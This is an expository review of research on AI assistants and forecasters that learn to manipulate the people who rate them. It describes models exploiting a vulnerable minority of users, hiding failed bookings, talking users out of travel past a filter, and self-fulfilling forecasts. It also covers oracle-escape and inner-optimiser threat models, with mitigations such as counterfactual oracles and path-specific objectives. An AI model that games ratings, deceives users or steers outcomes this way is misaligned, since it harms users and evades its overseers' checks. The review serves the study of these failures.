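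### Harming only the users who reward it

Most people with a drinking problem would probably not give a chatbot good ratings for encouraging them to drink, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users. Some were "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win good ratings from them. The rest gave good ratings to sensible advice. Notes from earlier conversations described the gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

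Even when only 2% of users were people whose feedback could be gamed, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the others appropriate advice.

Average ratings would hardly reveal this. Suppose that 98% of users give the assistant a 7 whatever happens, and that the vulnerable 2% raise their rating from 4 to 9 when it starts to encourage them. The average rises only from 6.94 to 7.04, which the company would see as a slight improvement. A random sample of 50 conversations would contain one vulnerable user on average.

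The notes made vulnerable users easy to recognise, but the model could also identify them without such obvious clues. In further experiments, half of the users were gameable. In one version, the notes differed only in saying that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to use this difference faster than it had learned to use the descriptions of gullible people, possibly because calling a user gullible had made it more cautious at first. In another version, both kinds of user began with identical messages, so the model had to tell them apart during the conversation. It gave harmful replies in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% with the others.

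All of this depends on at least some people giving good ratings to replies that harm them. Williams and colleagues consider that plausible for a small minority. The GPT-4o episode supports the milder claim that many real users like agreeable replies. Williams and colleagues also cite Wen and colleagues (2024), whose experiments with human raters found that RLHF can teach models to mislead people about whether an answer is correct.

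### Safety data and filters

Williams and colleagues first tried to prevent the harm by adding examples from standard safety datasets to every round of training, but this did little even when those examples made up 75% of the data. It improved the models' scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Even without the safety data, the harmful models often scored no worse than the original model on these tests, and the tests detected no difference when 2% of users were gameable. A developer who relied on them might conclude that the safety data had solved the problem.

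The other approach was to have GPT-4o-mini examine each conversation and remove the harmful ones before training. Versions of this included one that gave GPT-4o-mini written principles and another that used the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best.

In booking assistance, the filter stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The model instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather. The judge had access to the failed booking and explicit instructions to treat hiding it as deception, but it still let many of these conversations through. A user would soon discover a false confirmation, but someone who has decided not to travel may never find out that the tool was broken. Even a survey weeks later might not reveal this kind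 of steering.

In therapy talk and political questions, the judge removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the model still learned to behave harmfully. Training on borderline replies was apparently enough to cause this.

### Why size helped in one setting and hurt in others

In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 chat models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, in adapted versions of the therapy talk, action advice and political questions environments. Half of the users in each environment were gameable. In action advice, for example, these users wrote as if they wanted approval for something they had nearly decided to do.

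The team used a different training method, GRPO. For each message, the model wrote five replies, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rated them from the user's point of view, and training made the better-rated replies more likely. Each run used 600 messages, and the team ran every combination of model and environment three times. GPT-4.1-mini scored how harmful the replies were, and the main measure was how much more harmful they were for gameable users than for other users.

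In therapy talk, larger models exploited gameable users less. The rank correlation between size and exploitation was −0.84, where −1 would mean that every larger model was safer than every smaller one. Larger models tended to exploit them more in action advice (+0.81) and political questions (+0.72). The result for political questions is less reliable, because leaving out a single model could reduce the correlation to 0.12.

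Therapy talk and action advice both involve a user who is considering something harmful, so the team changed action advice step by step to find out what caused the reversal. Just telling the model it was a therapy chatbot removed the link between model size and greater harm. Adding notes describing users as vulnerable made little further difference. When the team also made the two groups' messages similar in style, larger models were safer than smaller ones, much as in therapy talk.

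Eshuijs and colleagues conclude that larger models respond better to explicit signs that caution is needed, such as the role of a therapist, and that they are also better at detecting and exploiting a user's desire for approval.

The ratings themselves may explain part of the difference. In political questions, how far a reply agreed with the user's politics accounted for about 65% of the variation in gameable users' ratings. In therapy talk, encouragement of harmful behaviour accounted for only about 5%, and replies that asked the user questions tended to get better ratings. A model could therefore please a therapy user without encouraging the drinking. (The 5% may be low partly because the models wrote few harmful replies for users to rate.)

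The reversal is about model size, although the paper's title is about safety training. Eshuijs and colleagues tested safety training separately from size only in therapy talk, where they compared two chat models with their base models, which were the same size but had not been trained to be safe and follow instructions. The base models exploited gameable users about as much as the smallest chat models did, while their chat versions showed little or no exploitation. So the additional training, and not size alone, probably protected the larger chat models. The comparison doesn't separate safety training from training to follow instructions, and it provides no evidence that safety training made models worse in the other two environments.

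Safety training can protect a model because GRPO only reinforces replies the model produces. If none of its five replies to a drinker encourages drinking, GRPO has no such reply to reward. Williams and colleagues used KTO with the best-rated conversations from a much larger pool. If a model gives a harmful reply once in 1,000 attempts, the chance of finding at least one is about 0.5% among five replies but about 15% among 160.

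On this account, safety training may only delay the harm. One 4-billion-parameter model showed no exploitation for the first half of training, then rapidly became worse than the two smaller models in its family. Before training, it had looked as safe as the larger models that stayed mostly harmless. Most public safety tests did not predict which models would become harmful either. The exception, a sycophancy test, predicted the results well in action advice but not in therapy talk.

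In both sets of experiments, language models played the users. Eshuijs and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rate 3,300 of the replies again from the user's point of view, and its rating was within one point of the original only 12% of the time. Its harmfulness scores were within one point of the originals 82% of the time. The experiments are therefore much better evidence of how models respond to a pattern of ratings than of how real people would rate the replies.

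### Optimising for wellbeing

If approval is a poor guide to whether a conversation helped, an alternative is to ask users later. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies offer at least one optional mode for helping people with their lives, optimised for long-term wellbeing. Users would choose whether the assistant should carry out requests, think with them or challenge them, and they could always overrule it. The company would follow up with volunteers days or weeks later, using established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale and questions about the decision at hand. At first it would use the answers only to evaluate the assistant, and it would use them for training once researchers had validated them.

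The proposal responds to two studies of real people that Anderson and colleagues cite. Luettgau and colleagues (2025) found that people readily followed personal advice from AI systems but their wellbeing did not improve. Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that sycophantic models made people more dependent and less inclined to act for the benefit of others.

Training on delayed wellbeing surveys is only a proposal in this paper. Meta's account of Reels describes questions about the video a user has just watched, and OpenAI's two statements don't mention wellbeing surveys as a reward. Some developer may already train on such surveys without having said so publicly.

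One practical obstacle is the number of answers needed to detect a small improvement. Suppose answers on a ten-point scale have a standard deviation of 2 points, and a new version of the assistant truly raises the average by 0.1. The company would need about 3,200 answers for each version before the difference equalled two standard errors. If one in 20 users answered, it would have to contact 64,000 users per version. The company would then know which version did better, but not which of the hundreds of the assistant's replies to each person had made the difference.

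Anderson and colleagues suggest three ways to get a more useful signal, which require very different amounts of resources. The one that requires the least is to score single replies for qualities that psychologists associate with wellbeing, such as whether the assistant supports the user emotionally without endorsing a doubtful claim. The second requires more, and is to train a model to predict how a conversation will turn out for the user and reward the assistant according to the prediction. The third requires the most, and is to compare whole conversations by their later results and prefer those that left people with less regret or greater clarity.

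Scoring single replies avoids rewarding the assistant for its influence on later answers, but it helps users only if the chosen qualities lead to better lives. The other two options depend on what people later report. Regret and clarity seem especially easy to influence through the user's beliefs. An assistant that persuaded a woman that leaving her husband was her only choice might give her great clarity and no regret, whether or not the decision was good. For this sort of reason, Anderson and colleagues want developers to set explicit limits on manipulation and unjustified agreement. The booking experiment suggests that such limits may be hard to enforce when the influence is subtle.

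Good advice can also lower a survey score for a while. Someone who has just admitted to a gambling problem may feel worse for months, and Anderson and colleagues stress that discomfort can be part of a better life. People also get used to improvements, so a real benefit may no longer show in their answers by the time the company surveys them. No single delay between advice and survey suits every kind of advice.

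They acknowledge the objection that long-term follow-up is noisy and threatens privacy, and ask for as little data as possible from people who have opted in. But they argue that companies already optimise for engagement and retention, which can affect people's lives just as much without anyone checking the results. This is a good argument for measuring wellbeing, but a weaker one for using the measurements as a reward. People who volunteer for a wellbeing mode and keep answering its surveys may also differ from those who stop, which is the same problem as with the 15 missing users.

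Using the surveys for evaluation first would give the company a measure that the assistant had not been trained on. That advantage lasts only as long as the company doesn't use the results to choose which version to release. If it tested several assistants and repeatedly chose the one with the highest average score, it could still select one that raised its average by driving away its unhappiest users.

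## Training predictors without feedback from their own influence

Developers can train a forecaster on real outcomes without rewarding its influence if they score only the forecasts that nobody read. This may let them avoid a trade-off that companies face with user surveys, where keeping the answers out of training also means losing what the assistant could have learned from them.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) based a design called the counterfactual oracle on this idea in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. As a worst case, they assume that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and that at least one of its possible answers would get people to release it from confinement.

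### Scoring only unread forecasts

Suppose a counterfactual oracle took over the Thursday forecasts of petrol shortages. Each week would go like this:

1. The oracle states a probability.
2. A random draw decides, with some small probability, to hide the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure.
3. If the draw hides the answer, nobody ever reads it. An automated system waits to see what happens over the weekend and scores the forecast.
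4. Otherwise the oracle receives a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.

Write $e$ for the probability of an erasure and $q_0$ for the chance of a shortage when nobody reads the forecast. With the Brier loss, the oracle's expected loss from stating $p$ is

$$e\,\big[(p-q_0)^2 + q_0(1-q_0)\big].$$

These are the usual terms for error and unpredictability, but $q_0$ does not depend on $p$, so the oracle can reduce only its error and scores best by reporting $q_0$. Under this design, McCarthy's assumption holds for every forecast that counts towards the score.

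In the bank-run example, suppose the chance of a run is 20% if the newspaper prints no forecast. Under ordinary scoring, the newspaper's forecaster did best by publishing 100%. A counterfactual oracle that stated 100% would have an expected loss of 0.80 whenever the draw hid its answer, compared with 0.16 for stating 20%. It would also gain nothing by talking its way out of confinement, since it has already received its zero by the time anyone reads the answer. (The oracle must not be able to tamper with the automated scoring.)

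The design removes the reward for steering, but the predictor still influences outcomes because people read and react to most of its answers. Each answer predicts what would happen if nobody read it, so it can be wrong once people do. Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated this by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. After a published prediction, a company earned 70% of what it would otherwise have earned, plus 60% of the predicted figure. For a company that would have earned 6, the correct unread prediction was 6, but publishing it raised the profit to 7.8. An accurate published prediction would have been 10.5. The network's error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on published ones.

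For warnings, this kind of inaccuracy can be useful. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that defeat themselves. No published forecast could be accurate in the epidemic example, but a counterfactual oracle can correctly answer 60%, the chance if the authority gets no forecast and leaves the schools open. When the authority reads this answer, it closes the schools and the chance falls to 5%. Readers only have to understand that the 60% refers to a winter without the forecast.

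The main drawback is a shortage of training data. If the draw hid one petrol forecast in 20, the oracle would learn from fewer than three forecasts a year, and drivers would have no forecast for those weekends. Somebody must also make sure that each question with a hidden forecast gets an answer. A hospital that asks whether a treatment will work has to try the treatment even when it cannot read the forecast.

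After an erasure, the hospital must not ask a second oracle the same question either. Otherwise, the first oracle would predict what happens when people read the second one's answer, which might be self-fulfilling. Several newspapers with separate oracles would have a similar problem if they hid their forecasts on different days.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which erasures happen only inside the world model the system uses to make its forecasts. Forecasts then never have to be withheld from real readers, but they are only as good as the system's model of a world without them.

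Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design limits how much the oracle can influence outcomes, but doesn't remove its incentive to do so. It restricts the oracle to a short list of answers that its designers consider safe, such as yes and no. People always read the answer and the score depends on what happens next, so the oracle could still gain from a self-fulfilling answer. They warn against asking it about outcomes that it could make likely just by naming them. A bank run is probably one of these, since a newspaper could start one by reporting that the oracle had answered "yes".

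### Whether careful credit assignment is enough

Wei Dai (2019) described the design in ordinary machine-learning terms in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*. The model learns from labelled cases as they arrive, and the random draw picks which cases it trains on.

Instead of hiding forecasts, developers could train a model on questions about past events. They would show the model what people knew before an event, ask for a forecast and compare it with the known result. This gives the model no incentive to steer the outcome, and it provides many more training cases than occasionally hiding forecasts would.

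However, old questions may differ from the ones people ask now. *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* recommends making the training cases as similar as possible to the cases the system will face. In its scheme, any case may become a training case, and the developers decide which ones do only after the system has answered. The system therefore can't behave well only on training cases, whereas a model trained only on historical questions might recognise a live question and answer it differently.

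Both methods depend on credit assignment, which means controlling which results training uses to reinforce which outputs. If a forecast never affects the result that scores it, training never reinforces a forecast for fulfilling itself. Sceptics reply that a very capable model could work out that self-fulfilling forecasts exist without having made one. That seems right, but the model would also need a goal that influencing outcomes serves, such as a good score on its published forecasts. Training on unread forecasts doesn't reward that goal, but it can't rule it out. The online discussion of *Problems with Counterfactual Oracles* includes a similar doubt about whether the design prevents all manipulation.

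A more concrete problem arises over many weeks, because a published forecast can affect the outcomes on which later, hidden forecasts are scored. Suppose that one oracle's alarming forecasts lead drivers to fill up every Friday. Shortages then occur on 90% of weekends, including those when the draw hides the forecast. This oracle has an expected loss of 0.09 on its hidden forecasts, compared with 0.25 for an oracle whose calmer forecasts leave the chance of a shortage at 50%.

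Armstrong and O'Rourke's oracle gains no extra reward by doing this, since its reward covers a single question. But a company that ran several oracles for a year and kept the one with the best record on hidden forecasts would choose the alarming one, much as selection favoured the cooperators in Krueger and colleagues' tests. To remove the incentive, developers also have to control how they choose between models.

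### Consequence-invariant training

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) include the choice between models in their training rule. They propose the Scientist AI Predictor, which estimates the probability that a statement is true, given a fixed dataset. The paper contains requirements, arguments and proofs, but no trained system.

The training data are divided into facts and things people have said. Measurements, program outputs and proven theorems count as facts. Nearly everything else is treated as a "communication act", such as a record that the Flat Earth Society made a certain claim in 2025. The Predictor has to estimate whether the claim is true, and Bengio and colleagues hope that this will keep it from imitating the people in its data and their goals.

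Their central requirement is consequence-invariant training. The training objective, the rule for updating the model and the rule for choosing between checkpoints (versions of the model saved during training) must not reward, penalise, rank or select a Predictor because of the consequences of deploying its answers. This applies to actual, predicted and desired consequences.

The requirement rules out reinforcement learning on later outcomes. It also rules out releasing several checkpoints and keeping the one whose forecasts turn out most accurate, because that could reward steering. Developers have to compare checkpoints on the fixed data instead. They may add deployment outcomes to a later model's training data, but only as ordinary records to be explained. Repeated retraining of this kind tends towards fixed points, so one model's influence can still affect the next, even though training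 doesn't reward that influence.

*The Case for Scientist AI*, a plain-language account from LawZero, where Bengio and several co-authors work, gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil in the World Cup. He can make an accurate forecast by predicting that Brazil will lose and then throwing the match. LawZero argues that a Predictor that is never rewarded for the effects of its forecasts has no incentive to change them to bring those effects about.

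The rule applies to what developers do, so it doesn't stop customers from selecting models by renewing the service with the best record.

Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical version. Let $\sigma$ be any relabelling of possible futures that leaves the past unchanged and preserves the prior, meaning the probabilities assigned before seeing any data. A Predictor $Q$ is consequence-invariant if

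$$Q(y \mid x) = Q(\sigma y \mid \sigma x)$$

for every such relabelling and every statement $y$ in context $x$. Training is consequence-invariant if relabelling makes no difference to it: a step that turns one model into another must be exactly as likely as the step between their relabelled versions.

In one of their examples, a marker starts at zero on a number line and moves one step left or right at a time. If the Predictor publishes any probability between 25% and 75% for a step to the right, that becomes the true probability. It could therefore steer the marker to +10 by publishing 75% whenever the marker is to the left of +10 and 25% whenever it is to the right. These forecasts would all be accurate, so checking their accuracy would not reveal the steering.

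The definition excludes this behaviour. Left and right are interchangeable in the example, so an invariant Predictor that publishes 75% when the marker is at +5 must publish 25% when the marker is at −5. The steering Predictor publishes 75% at both positions.

An invariant Predictor could still steer the marker back to zero, because zero is its own mirror image. The definition protects against steering only between futures that the prior treats alike. A bank run and a quiet week have different causes and effects, so there may be no relabelling that swaps them, and the mathematical condition may then do little to protect depositors from a Predictor that steers toward a run. The verbal rule would still apply. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the exact relation between the verbal and mathematical versions needs more work, and that the mathematical one is hard to verify from a model's answers.

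### Explicit choice among fixed points

The Predictor can still answer questions about its own influence, such as how likely a run would be if the newspaper published 10%. Its answers to such questions amount to an estimate of the function $f$. A separate program, the Scaffold, then decides what to publish. It looks for a forecast that the Predictor would still give after taking account of its publication:

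$$p = Q\big(y \mid x, \mathrm{do}(\text{publish } p)\big).$$

The "do" means that the Predictor treats publication as an action from outside and does not read it as evidence about the bank.

If there are several such forecasts, the Scaffold has to choose among them by explicit criteria that people can audit. In the bank example, it would find forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90%, and could choose 10% if the developers had listed bank runs as a harm to avoid. Scoring only the forecaster's error, as Boeken and colleagues propose, would not determine which one to choose.

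The Scaffold also uses the Predictor to estimate how likely a listed harm is if the forecast is published and if nothing is published. As a guardrail, it withholds the forecast if publication would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a set amount. For example, if publishing a 90% forecast of a bank run would raise the chance of a run from 20% to 90%, the odds would go from 1:4 to 9:1, a factor of 36, so a guardrail against bank runs should withhold that forecast.

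When there is no fixed point, the Scaffold can publish the forecast closest to the probability that results from publishing it. In the epidemic example this is 30%, which triggers the school closures and lowers the true chance to 5%, a gap of 25 points. If the authority acted only at 35%, the smallest gap would come from a forecast just below 35%, which would leave the schools open and the chance of an epidemic at 60%. The same seemingly technical rule makes an epidemic unlikely in one case and likely in the other, so whoever writes the criteria has to consider their effects.

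This design removes the reward for steering from the Predictor's training and leaves the remaining influence to a program that people can inspect. The program may be designed to steer outcomes, as when it selects the 10% forecast. The program also depends on the Predictor knowing how people react. Bengio and colleagues suggest setting up toy situations in which forecasts affect outcomes and adding the results to the training data. It is an open question whether lessons from toy situations would carry over to frightened depositors.

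### How rare a dangerous predictor would be

Training might produce a Predictor that steers outcomes even if it never rewards steering. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of a listed harm beyond a limit set by the designers. They consider harms that a system could cause only by underestimating risk in a coordinated way across many questions. They argue that few of the possible Predictors make the combination of errors needed to cause such a harm, and that training has no signal that would lead to one of those Predictors.

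They group Predictors with similar training loss and prove that, at every step of training,

$$\Pr(\text{dangerous}) \le C_{\mathrm{bad}} \times R_{\mathrm{shell}}.$$

Here $R_{\mathrm{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group when the networks are still random, and $C_{\mathrm{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a group. The proof applies these two limits to each group and adds up the results.

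In the paper's example, a Predictor guards a mental-health chatbot. Seriously harming 100 users might require the Predictor to misjudge 100 messages to each of them, or 10,000 messages in all. If 1% of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be $10^{-20000}$.

Bengio and colleagues stress that this is an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the share is reassuringly small almost entirely because the illustration assumes independence. If one Predictor in a million had a general blind spot that caused all 10,000 errors, the share would be at least $10^{-6}$. A neural network uses many of the same internal features to answer different questions, so errors with a common cause are quite plausible. Bengio and colleagues accept a version of this point in the paper's appendix, where they say that dangerous Predictors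 could be much more common if the harmful errors hardly affect the training loss.

A small starting share is also not enough. If it were $10^{-12}$ and training multiplied it by $10^{12}$, the bound would be 1 and would exclude nothing. Consequence-invariance is a reason to expect a much smaller factor, because training does not select for models that cause harm, but it doesn't prove that the factor is small. Bengio and colleagues say that neither the starting share nor the factor can be computed directly in practice. Finding many dangerous Predictors could refute the claim that they are rare, but failing to find any would not confirm it.

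Bengio and colleagues address the objection that a capable system trained to predict well might come to influence the world by accident, since influence helps with prediction. They reply that each training run uses fixed data, so a Predictor gains nothing in that run by manipulating later data. The Predictor also keeps no memory between queries, which makes long-term manipulation harder.

The other objection concerns inner optimisers, processes inside a network that pursue a goal its training objective never specified. Bengio and colleagues reply that the network would still have to make the rare pattern of coordinated errors, wherever the goal came from. They also want the system to support its answers with statements in ordinary language, and the Predictor to estimate the probabilities of those statements. A hidden plan would then tend to show up or cause inconsistencies. They concede that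 knowledge the network can't put into words might escape this check.

The reply about rarity is weakest against the strongest part of the objection, the possibility of an inner optimiser. An inner optimiser would be a single cause of thousands of errors, so we can infer little about how unlikely it is from the number of errors. The reply about fixed data is better, but it covers only goals that training would reward through influence, and a network might acquire some other goal by accident.

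LawZero claims more than the theorem supports when it writes that "SAI training does not produce a schemer". The theorem gives a low probability only if both quantities are small. It also does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or systems in which several Predictors interact.

### Answering with a set

Jobst Heitzig, a researcher at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, objects to asking an oracle what would happen if nobody read its answer, because the person asking is about to read it and the question therefore describes a situation that won't occur. In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) accepts that answers influence events and tries to remove the oracle's choice between self-fulfilling answers by having it report a set of probabilities determined by a fixed rule.

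Let $f(C)$ be the probability of the event after the oracle reports the set $C$, and let $f(\varnothing)$ be the probability if it reports nothing. Heitzig calls a set strongly self-consistent if

$$C = \{\, f(C') : C' \subseteq C \,\}.$$

The oracle's answer is a set of probabilities. If a reader acts on any part of the set, the resulting probability will still be in it. Every probability in the set could also result from a reader acting on some part of it. The oracle reports the smallest such set.

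The epidemic example shows how to find this set. Suppose the authority closes the schools if the reported set contains any value of 30% or more. With no report, the schools stay open and the chance is 60%, so 60% belongs to the set. Reporting 60% closes the schools and lowers the chance to 5%, so 5% belongs too. If the report contains only 5%, the schools stay open and the chance is 60%. If it contains both values, the schools close and the chance is 5%. Neither report adds a new value, so the set contains only 5% and 60%.

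Heitzig proves that a smallest set always exists and is never empty. The proof uses the Knaster–Tarski theorem, which requires only that enlarging a set never removes reactions to its parts. The proof doesn't require people to react smoothly, unlike the 1954 argument for a single accurate forecast. If the report has no effect on the event, the set contains only the ordinary probability. Heitzig also gives a rounded version that a computer can find in a limited number of steps.

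The result is simpler when the answer is a range. Suppose that a higher forecast never lowers the true probability, that the probability changes smoothly with the forecast, and that people never react to a range more extremely than to the single values in it. The range then extends from the probability without a report to the fixed point that repeated retraining would reach from there. For the bank with a 20% chance of a run without a report, the range is 10% to 20%.

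This answer leaves out the fixed point at 90%. In a similar example, Heitzig considers a startup whose chance of success is 40% without a forecast. Forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% would each be accurate if made. The smallest set contains values from 10% to about 26% and a few scattered ones up to 40%, so the founder couldn't tell from it that a forecast of 80% or 90% would also be accurate. A second version of the rule includes every accurate single forecast, but its answer is 10% to 90%. Heitzig leaves open which version is better.

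A user can plan for the worst value in a set. Heitzig suggests using sets in guardrails. For example, a guardrail with a limit of 15% could approve an action whose risk is 5% to 10%, block one at 20% to 30%, and refer one at 10% to 20% to a person. But a user can't tell from a set how to bring about the better values. The health authority would learn more from the two conditional forecasts, 60% with open schools and 5% with closed ones, than from "5% or 60%". A range of this kind also differs from a margin of error, because it reflects people's reactions and may be wide even if the oracle knows everything else.

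The rule also leaves some ways to steer. Heitzig would train a network to predict the outcome of each possible report and let a separate program search for the smallest set. The network could still influence the report by misstating one of those predictions. If it falsely predicted a 70% chance of a run under silence, the program would report 70% to 90%, and a run would become likely. Nobody would test the false prediction, because the newspaper never stays silent, just as nobody tested the AI adviser's false claim about product A.

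Heitzig therefore requires that no training signal pass through the program's choice of a set. Developers would also have to avoid selecting networks by their accuracy after release. The newspaper could withhold a few forecasts at random, as Armstrong and O'Rourke propose, to find out what happens when no forecast is published.

### One bank, three designs

The bank-run formula shows how much influence remains when each design works as intended. The table compares calm depositors, among whom the chance of a run is 20% if no forecast is published, with nervous ones, among whom it is 70%. It assumes both groups react to published forecasts according to the same formula.

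| Design | Calm depositors | Nervous depositors |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual oracle | Publishes 20%; the chance becomes 15.8% | Publishes 70%; the chance becomes 71.8% |
| Scaffold that avoids listed harms | Publishes 10%; the chance becomes 10% | Publishes 10%; the chance becomes 10% |
| Smallest self-consistent range | Publishes 10–20%; the chance becomes 10–15.8% | Publishes 70–90%; the chance becomes 71.8–90% |

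None of these designs rewards the predictor for causing a run, but all three affect the depositors. When the depositors are nervous, the counterfactual oracle and the range make a run slightly or considerably more likely than publishing no forecast would. Only the Scaffold prevents a run, and it does so by choosing the forecast for its effect. An operator who had bet against the bank could use the same program to choose a forecast of 90%, which would be just as accurate.

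## Rewarding agents for outcomes they are meant to change

A company that trains a forecaster can ignore the forecaster's influence on events, because its job is only to predict them. But people consult an assistant about sleep, work and family to change how they live. If the company kept every effect on users out of the reward, as consequence-invariant training requires, it could reward advice only for looking good, not for helping. The company would then be rewarding approval again, which encourages flattery.

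The argument that outcomes also fail, as a check on approval, has five premises:

1. The assistant's reward depends on a measured outcome, such as survey answers about wellbeing.
2. The assistant can influence that measurement.
3. Some of this influence raises the measurement without making users better off.
4. Training finds that kind of influence.
5. Nobody notices in time to prevent serious harm.

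The argument needs all five, and there is a serious objection to each.

### Objections to the premises

A developer can avoid using real outcomes by simulating them, as Liang and colleagues did for shopping advice. Their simulator could work without reading the chatbot's answers, so the chatbot could not distort the simulator's predictions. A simulator for sleep advice would have to read the advice in order to simulate its effect.

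Many outcomes are also hard to change. If following an AI system's advice does as little for people's wellbeing as Luettgau and colleagues found, manipulation may not affect wellbeing much either. But a user's survey answers can change without any change in their life. If the assistant couldn't change the outcome at all, its reward would vary only by chance. The company would be safe from steering, but the assistant would learn nothing from the reward about how to help.

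Some influence raises a score without helping anyone, but this may not matter much if helping is the easier way to raise the score. Even an imperfect outcome measure can reveal errors that approval does not. In the shopping study, Liang and colleagues scored a purchase that failed the customer's requirement as −1, no purchase as 0, and the cheapest suitable item as 1. Customers of the chatbot trained on immediate ratings averaged −0.16, so on average they would have done better to buy nothing. Customers of the chatbot trained with simulated outcomes averaged 0.43. An outcome measure can therefore be worth using even if the assistant can influence it somewhat, as long as it is harder to distort than approval.

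Training may also fail to find the harmful influence. Anderson and colleagues describe long-term wellbeing as a credit-assignment problem because feedback becomes sparse and noisy as the delay grows, and training increasingly follows whatever signal is plentiful. An agent would find it very hard to learn either manipulation or helpful advice this way if the effects took two months to appear.

A shorter delay doesn't solve the problem, because some harmful influence is rewarded immediately. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives two examples of recommender systems. One can show conspiracy theories to a user, Bob, who dislikes them until they convince him. The system loses 100 points for the first theory it shows and earns 100 for each later one, so converting Bob raises its total score only if it plans at least three steps ahead.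 The other system can show clickbait, which gets clicks at once but makes users trust the service less. There, only a system that plans further ahead has a reason to stop.

Finally, somebody may notice the problem, as happened when OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering version of GPT-4o within days, but anyone could see that flattery by reading the replies. An assistant that gradually persuades people to accept poor sleep might produce no complaints. In experiments by Williams and colleagues, publicly available safety tests failed to detect a model that harmed only the 2% of simulated users who rewarded it.

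The strength of the argument depends on the outcome. A cheerful message could change how users answer a mood survey on the same day, so the argument is strong in that case. It is weak for an exam that strangers mark, unless the assistant can help the student cheat.

### Rewarding only some causal paths

To separate wanted from unwanted influence, a developer could ask how the advice changed the score. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, showed how to read an agent's possible incentives from a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. An agent has an incentive to control something only if arrows lead from its action to that thing, and from there to its reward. In a simple diagram for sleep advice, two paths lead to the survey answer:

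- advice → hours of sleep → survey answer
- advice → hours of sleep the user wants → survey answer

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes rewarding an agent only for its effects along chosen paths. The paper calls part of the agent's environment "delicate" if that part is easy to manipulate and hard to write a reward for, as a person's political beliefs might be. The training procedure scores each action as if the delicate part had developed the way it would have after some default action.

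Suppose the company treats the amount of sleep that users want as delicate. Write $S_a$ for the hours a user sleeps after advice $a$, and $Z_{\bar a}$ for the hours they would want after the default $\bar a$, which here is no advice. The reward is then

$$R(S_a, Z_{\bar a}) \quad \text{instead of} \quad R(S_a, Z_a).$$

Say that users rate their sleep at 10, minus two points for every hour by which it falls short of what they want.

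| Advice | Hours slept | Hours wanted | Survey answer | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Keep a regular bedtime | 6.5 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Six hours is plenty | 6 | 6.5 | 9 | 6 |

Telling users that six hours is plenty earns a higher score when the survey answer is the measure, but the regular bedtime earns a higher path-specific score. This is because the path-specific score gives no credit for lowering how much sleep users want.

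Farquhar and his co-authors illustrate the method with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is blocking the short path beside a river. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, so an ordinary agent pushes the person into the river. An agent with the path-specific objective plans as if the person will stay on the path, so it goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short path. It has no incentive to push the person in or to pull them out.

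Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service, where selecting the most accurate recommenders had made readers' interests drift faster. They scored each recommender as if readers' interests had followed a baseline. Three ways of setting the baseline slowed the drift with no meaningful loss of accuracy. None stopped it, because even random recommendations cause some drift in this simulation. The method therefore protects people only if the delicate part, here readers' interests, is also "stable", meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues say that stability is hard to prove.

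For a wellbeing assistant, the path-specific score would be hard to calculate. Users who have heard that six hours of sleep is plenty answer 9, and nobody observes the 6 they would have given with their old expectations. Experiments can identify such effects only over a single step. Over several steps, a user's sleep also changes how much sleep they later want, and separating the paths requires a simulation or further assumptions.

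The company would also have to decide what counts as delicate. If users' expectations count, the assistant would get no credit for helping a perfectionist expect less of herself. If they don't, it would again score best by saying "six hours is plenty."

### Penalising changes in preferences

A developer can also penalise the system for changing people too much, instead of removing a path from the reward. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) first train a model on records of what users saw and chose, to infer how their preferences change. This lets them simulate the effect of a new recommender before deployment.

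They then compare these changes with two "safe" baselines: the preferences users started with, and the preferences they would have developed if the recommendations had been random. The penalised recommender's reward is the sum of the chosen items' values according to users' current preferences, their starting preferences, and their preferences under random recommendations.

| Preferences used to judge the items | Ordinary long-term training | Penalised long-term training |
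|---|---|---|
| Current | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Starting | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Under random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Users of the ordinary recommender ended up liking items that they would originally have considered worthless. The penalty prevented most of this but lowered the score on current preferences by about 30%. The other two scores rose, which is unsurprising because training directly rewarded them, but the simulated preferences also stayed visibly closer to the baselines.

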